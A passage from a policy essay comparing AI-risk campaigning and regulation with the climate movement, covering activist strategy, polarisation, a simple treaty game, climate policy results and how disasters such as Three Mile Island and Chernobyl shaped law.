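The British climate campaign found a way round this serious difficulty. Friends of the Earth asked for a legal limit on emissions and an official adviser but left the methods open, so its supporters never had to change their minds about nuclear power. An AI campaign could likewise demand a licensing body with the power to set and revise its own technical limits. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a similar power to change the amount of computing at which a model counts as especially risky.

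Leicht also worries about capture, because a large movement needs people who care about jobs, copyright, the environment or the power of big companies, and those causes may take it over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed" by people who misunderstand the problem, such as those who make arguments about data centres' water use. The London march of 5 December is some evidence for this. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. When PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together in February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that its members disagreed about much but had all concluded that AI should slow down (Transformer's *Scream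 if you want to move slower!*).

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised voters will shape the law. On this view, a movement with mixed aims is better than letting the industry shape it alone. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to "take side roads" to the subject of extinction, through worries about children and data centres. Both men can cite polls in which people rank extinction last among AI's risks.

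McCoy also doubted that talk of extinction would bring hundreds of people to a protest, but it seems to have done so since. PauseAI's rally in November, with its narrow demand for a moratorium on advanced systems, drew about 1,000 people, while the broader march two weeks later drew hundreds. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure is for PauseAI's own event and extinction had been in the news all autumn. But it fits Oliver and Marwell's argument that a campaign needs a few committed people, who in the case of AI are mostly those who fear extinction.

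Leicht also fears that officials will dismiss public support if they learn that donors paid to organise it. He thinks the 99 senators took the opposition to a ban on state laws seriously because it looked spontaneous. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), on a conservative blog, has already made this accusation about September's protests. But Leicht's argument is weakened by the other evidence of opinion that officials have, including polls in which most voters of both parties want stricter rules. No donor could have manufactured those. Many successful groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, also began with a patron's money.

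The danger from a radical flank is less speculative. Leicht accepts that militants can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, but he thinks this is unlikely for AI because the two share donors and vocabulary. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. Transformer's article argues that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to many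 attacks on oil executives. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Polarisation worries both sides of the dispute. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch, who used to work on environmental policy, said that AI campaigners had to avoid the climate movement's partisan split "at all costs". PauseAI accepts anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason. But most of the partners in October's walkout are progressive organisations. Some of them bring members and experience that AI campaigners badly need, but they may make it harder for a Republican senator to vote for a pause.

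Time may matter more than any of this. Miller told Transformer that he takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which also opposed an industry deeply embedded in the economy. That campaign took 20 years to win its law, from the forming of its committee in 1787 to 1807. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, and they will find both a slow-growing movement and Leicht's patient experts inadequate.

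Leicht proposes small organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as artists, workers or young people. His example is Encode, which pairs its work on advanced AI with laws to protect children. This approach has the better record so far. Encode helped sponsor SB 53, victims' families got the chatbot law passed, and residents have stopped data centres that national campaigners could not. But each of these groups wanted something that a state governor or town council could grant, while a pause in the development of superintelligence would need the agreement of at least the US and Chinese governments.

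## Will AI risk follow the climate path?

Climate campaigners, like AI campaigners, needed agreement from the United States and China. After more than thirty years of talks, no treaty in force holds either country to a fixed limit on emissions. If AI risk follows the same path, the coming decades will bring summits, disclosure rules and voluntary promises while AI systems keep getting more powerful. But the two problems differ in ways that could bring binding rules on AI much sooner, or make late rules useless.

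### Comparing the two problems

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Effect on the chance of early binding rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Months or years | Lowers it, because law is slow |
| Tracing harm to a culprit | Hard for any one disaster | Easy for a chatbot's victim, hard for lost jobs | Raises it for some harms only |
| Who to regulate | Billions of emitters | A few developers and chip makers | Raises it |
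| Substitutes | Now cheap | None for the most capable systems | Lowers it |
| Economic dependence | Everyone burns fuel daily | Mostly investment and share prices so far | Raises it now, less so later |
| Expert agreement | Strong | Weak | Lowers it |
| Warnings from insiders | Rare and mostly private | Frequent and public | Raises it |
| Party division | Very wide | Moderate | Raises it while it lasts |
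| Rivalry between states | Acting first costs money | Acting first may also cost a military lead | Lowers it |
| Reversing the damage | Partly possible | Impossible in the worst case | Little, but makes delay more dangerous |

The EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI will have taken more than six years to go from proposal to taking effect, and AI laboratories will have replaced their best models many times by then. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay that compares the two problems in detail, concludes that safety research must move faster than climate work did, or else governments must slow AI down. AI's speed does have one political advantage, because an official who serves for two years will see AI change in that time but will notice little change in the climate.

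Chatbots leave records, so Adam Raine's parents could read what ChatGPT had told him and knew which company to sue, whereas a flood victim cannot trace the damage to a particular ton of coal. This helps to explain why California passed its chatbot law so quickly. Such records are little help with existential risk, which has no victims yet, or with lost jobs, since an employer who cuts staff can always give another reason.

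*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of laboratories and "a dozen or two states", and suggests that AI might be the easier problem to solve. The essay slightly overstates the contrast, because governments can also regulate fossil fuels where companies extract them. A 2017 study traced 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers. But AI hardware is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Governments can control this supply when they want to, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though its motive was rivalry with China and had little to do with loss of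 control of AI.

Small groups of companies are also good at defending themselves, and the campaigns that beat them usually had a substitute to offer. The 2023 essay argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, so controls on nuclear weapons, and to some extent nuclear safety, may be a better model than climate. Customers will pay for ordinary reliability, such as software that doesn't delete their files, but a general who wants the strongest system available will not accept a weaker one as equivalent. The essay also predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars it takes to rebuild the energy system. That is true of tests and audits but not of a pause, because people would lose whatever the delayed systems would have done for them. The climate campaigner notes that the benefits claimed for AI include curing cancer,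 which nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels.

Limits on carbon dioxide threatened the fossil fuels that every household used daily. Most of the economy could still run without the newest AI models, so strict limits on them would hurt investors first, but that is a large group. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Energy companies made up about 3%, down from more than a quarter in 1980. Anyone whose pension follows the index has a small stake in the AI boom continuing. Firms will also come to depend on AI as they build it into their daily work, so strict limits would probably cost the economy less now than in ten years. It is unclear whether a crash in AI shares would help campaigners, because the companies would have less to spend on lobbying but voters might conclude that the danger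 had gone.

Scientists at Exxon forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s while the company stressed doubt in public, whereas AI researchers give their warnings openly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport reports that several Anthropic employees wrote online in September 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He thinks they are wrong. Such warnings recruit campaigners, as PauseAI found that month. But most people who give them keep building the systems, so critics can call the warnings marketing, and officials may infer that the danger is tolerable. Climate scientists also had temperature measurements and, in time, a consensus that reassured policymakers. The climate campaigner doubts that AI safety advocates have time to build a consensus.

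The parties are still closer together on AI than on climate, but that could change quickly. In an essay reposted in *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026), the conservative policy writer Oren Cass notes that President Trump is calling predictions of AI doom a hoax, as he has called predictions of climate doom.

### Rivalry and the chance to act late

Free riding can be less of a problem when only a few countries are involved. In the simplified version of Barrett's treaty model, ten countries shared the benefit of each cut in emissions, so a country acting alone lost 4 and gained 1. Suppose instead that only two countries can build the most advanced AI, and that a country that stops loses 4 but removes danger worth 5 to each of them. Each would have a net gain of 1 from stopping alone, so neither would need a treaty.

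Now suppose that a lead in AI is valuable, so that a country that carries on while the other stops gains 2 and the other loses 2. Stopping alone now brings

$$5 - 4 - 2 = -1$$

If both stop, each gets $10 - 4 = 6$, but a country that carries on while the other stops gets $5 + 2 = 7$. Each therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. A treaty could hold if the penalty for cheating were greater than 1, which requires a way to detect cheating. The numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on whether governments fear their own systems more than they value a lead, and on whether they can check on each other.

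*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will refuse to restrain AI. China rejected binding climate targets for years, and the essay counts it among the causes of the failure in Copenhagen. But in 2025 it installed 440 of the 690 gigawatts of renewable power capacity added worldwide, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency. The essay also suggests that American laboratories may find talk of an arms race convenient because it is an argument against strict rules at home. However, China had a commercial reason to build solar panels because it could sell them worldwide, and restraining AI would give it nothing comparable to export.

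Climate damage mostly builds up gradually, so late action still prevents some of it. The climate campaigner regrets that the movement treated 1.5°C of warming as a threshold for catastrophe, and had to explain in 2024, the first full year above it, that it was not too late to act. According to the 2023 essay, most AI risks also grow gradually, with a bit more spam, crime and job loss for each gain in capability. The exception is the point at which a system could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is. Human extinction would be permanent, and so are some smaller steps, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which a developer can never recall.

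### Writers who draw the analogy and writers who doubt it

Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that the two debates are alike. In both, experts speak of a point of no return, a few predict near-certain doom, and most of the public agrees that somebody should act. Dahlgren suspects that both fields lack political will more than technology, and quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove most of the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals. A similar claim about climate is fairly true now but was false in 1990, when solar power cost far too much to replace coal. For AI the claim is disputed, since Leicht's case against a mass movement rests on the view that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Dahlgren concedes that the effects of advanced AI are less well understood than those of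 warming.

The climate campaigner draws a lesson about adaptation, which climate groups long regarded as a form of surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. Researchers at GovAI, whom the essay quotes, make a similar case for AI. They argue that as the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control which systems they build, so societies should also prepare to limit the harm those systems do. This weakens the argument from small numbers, because more laboratories may join the current handful.

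Some writers use climate change to argue about whether AI's present harms should crowd out concern about future ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu had urged people to focus on the harm AI is already doing and stop worrying about superintelligence. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that nobody dismisses a famine in 2100 just because warming already causes wildfires. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that warming now and warming later are one process, whereas the narrow AI of the day might never lead to superintelligence. That objection was stronger before ChatGPT, because today's chatbots and the systems that laboratories hope will surpass people come from the same line of general-purpose models, though this does not prove that the laboratories will succeed.

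Other writers take the analogy as a reason for calm. Gila, a former software engineer, accepts that companies and armies will soon depend on AI agents whose goals nobody can set precisely, but still concludes that AI risk is like climate change, "real, but not existential". The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) treats AI alarm as the successor to climate alarm, but similarities between two groups of worried people are not evidence about either danger. Cass, who is more careful, thinks both risks are real and that people usually muddle through, and he wants less catastrophism and less complacency. He admits that his habit of rejecting predictions of cataclysm would serve him badly if one were imminent. Muddling through depends on having time to correct mistakes, so his argument is much stronger for job losses than for losing control of AI.

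Newport rejects the premise and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and object to treating it as a separate species. If they are right, the climate path is the wrong one to study, because governments regulated electricity and cars piece by piece as people learned what went wrong. Regulating AI this way would still leave plenty of room for binding law.

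In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as other global risks that governments have managed before. Nuclear inspectors have a small number of sites to inspect, as AI inspectors might. But governments agreed on most nuclear controls after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons did.

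### How much climate policy has achieved

Cass thinks that pragmatism on climate is winning. If so, climate is a poor example of failure, which is an objection to the whole comparison with AI. When governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in 2026 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026).

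Some of the improvement comes from changes in method. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered UNEP's figure from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a year, and attributed 0.1°C of that drop to methodological updates. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming on current policies at 2.7°C. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that this is slightly worse than last year's 2.6°C and the same as in 2021–2024. So most of the progress came before 2021, and the outlook has barely changed since.

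Since 2010 the cost of electricity has fallen by 89% from new solar plants and by 71% from onshore wind, and the cost of large batteries has fallen by about 95%, according to Dardour and colleagues. More than 90% of the big renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could have. Installed costs are expected to fall less over the next decade, by around 40% for solar and 20% for onshore wind.

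Emissions have responded, though not enough. They grew by 1.7% a year on average between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They came to 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. Had the old growth rate continued for those ten years, the total would have been about

$$58.4 \times \left(\frac{1.017}{1.008}\right)^{10} \approx 64$$

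billion tonnes, or roughly 9% higher. Policy can't take all the credit for the difference, because the pandemic and slower growth in China also held emissions down. But UNEP does find evidence that climate policies cut emissions, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris.

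UNEP also now says warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C. To come back down to that level by 2100 with the smallest possible overshoot, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or about 5.8% a year. If countries fully delivered on their pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15% over the same period, or less than 2% a year. According to the 2023 essay, the tide was turning and demand for fossil fuels was close to a permanent decline. But emissions from fossil fuels rose by another 0.4–1.1% in 2025.

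Whether climate policy has failed depends on the warming limit used to judge it. It has done a good deal to avoid 4°C of warming and has failed to keep warming below 1.5°C, and it could still succeed or fail at 2°C. Much of the success came from subsidies. From 2000 Germany paid above-market prices for solar power when hardly anyone else would buy it, and Chinese factories later drove down the price of panels. Neither the German payments nor the Chinese manufacturing depended on the public treating climate as its top priority.

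The climate record offers AI campaigners only limited comfort. Late and partial success is worth having when harm builds gradually, so the record is encouraging for people worried about jobs, fraud or children, but not for those who expect a system to escape human control within a few years, because a rule that arrives after that would be useless. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the cheap substitute for fossil fuels that drove much of the progress on climate.

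### Slow accumulation or an early burst

If AI risk follows the climate path, most new rules will be disclosure requirements for companies, summits will keep ending in declarations, and deadlines will slip, as the EU's already have. One or two percent of people will still name AI in Gallup's open-ended question. The gap between the parties on AI will widen towards the one on climate. The first three signs are already visible, and the party gap is the most useful one to track.

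The 2023 essay predicts more or less this path, with a patchwork of politically convenient measures. It gives two reasons not to despair. Organisations that had spent years on policy wrote many of the best provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, so work done before anyone is listening can be useful later. New technology can also make a law possible. For example, legislators could require a watermark on everything AI produces, but only once somebody invents one that is hard to remove. A cheap and reliable way to test whether a model is dangerous would matter far more, and might be AI's closest equivalent to the falling price of solar panels.

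If AI instead saw an early burst of statutes, like the environmental laws of 1969–1973, both parties would vote by huge margins for precise limits before anyone knew the cost, and a new agency would enforce them. Something like this has happened for narrow harms, as with the Take It Down Act. A lopsided vote for compulsory testing of advanced systems, like the testing Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would be the clearest sign that this was spreading to broader risks.

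A broad burst is unlikely in the near future because the public ranks AI far lower than it ranked pollution in 1970, and because the AI industry is better prepared than the carmakers were. Its investors were spending heavily on elections before Congress had passed any law on the most advanced systems.

### Rapid law after a disaster

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that governments restrained quickly after accidents. On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on health. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. It then made the companies redesign control rooms, retrain operators and plan evacuations with local authorities. The industry set up its own inspection body before the end of 1979.

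Chernobyl was far worse, and the response reached further. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on treaties to report nuclear accidents and help one another after them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and their last reactors closed in 1990.

The nuclear rules came fast partly because regulators already had the power to withhold a licence. No American agency has that power over AI models. The European Commission comes closer because it can fine the developers of general-purpose models. A disaster might well produce binding rules in Brussels before Washington. Coal and gas could also replace the electricity that the unbuilt reactors would have produced. People tend to overstate the effect of nuclear accidents. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979, because demand for electricity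 had slowed and building costs had soared.

Signs that AI was on this path would include a government ordering a company to withdraw a particular model within days of an accident, or the first legal requirement for a licence to train one. A treaty requiring governments to report serious AI accidents to each other would resemble the first agreement after Chernobyl, and would probably be the easiest of these steps to achieve.

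### Why a disaster may come too late or produce the wrong rule

Some disasters would leave nobody to legislate afterwards, and even after a survivable one, the law would take time to change. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes this case for acting before "another warning shot". Miotti leads ControlAI, which helps explain his urgency, but the argument doesn't depend on his forecasts. If capability grows quickly, there could be little time between the first accident that frightens people and one that nobody can contain.

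A frightened government may also choose the wrong rule. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity, and that babies born where pollution rose most weighed less. Germany closed eight reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and one estimate attributes about 1,100 extra deaths a year to its nuclear phase-out, mostly from burning more coal. Both responses reduced the nuclear risk that had recently alarmed people but increased air pollution, a risk they had grown used to.

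Something similar could happen with AI. After an attack by an AI agent, legislators might restrict what agents can do online without limiting the training of stronger models. A government might also take over the laboratories, citing security, and speed up military work. These measures would be binding, but they could make loss of control more likely.

A disaster may not lead to much change. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the recent effects of climate change, yet in November the governments at COP31 could not agree on their main text. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws the same lesson from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022. It follows the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace what exists, all at once.

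The essay applies this to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people read the incident as a warning shot about autonomous systems. They were shocked at first, but then came the counter-argument that the hack was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The essay predicts that the news will move on, as it has after every storm and flood, unless a movement keeps up the pressure. It argues that AI campaigners already have plenty of policy proposals but lack such a movement.
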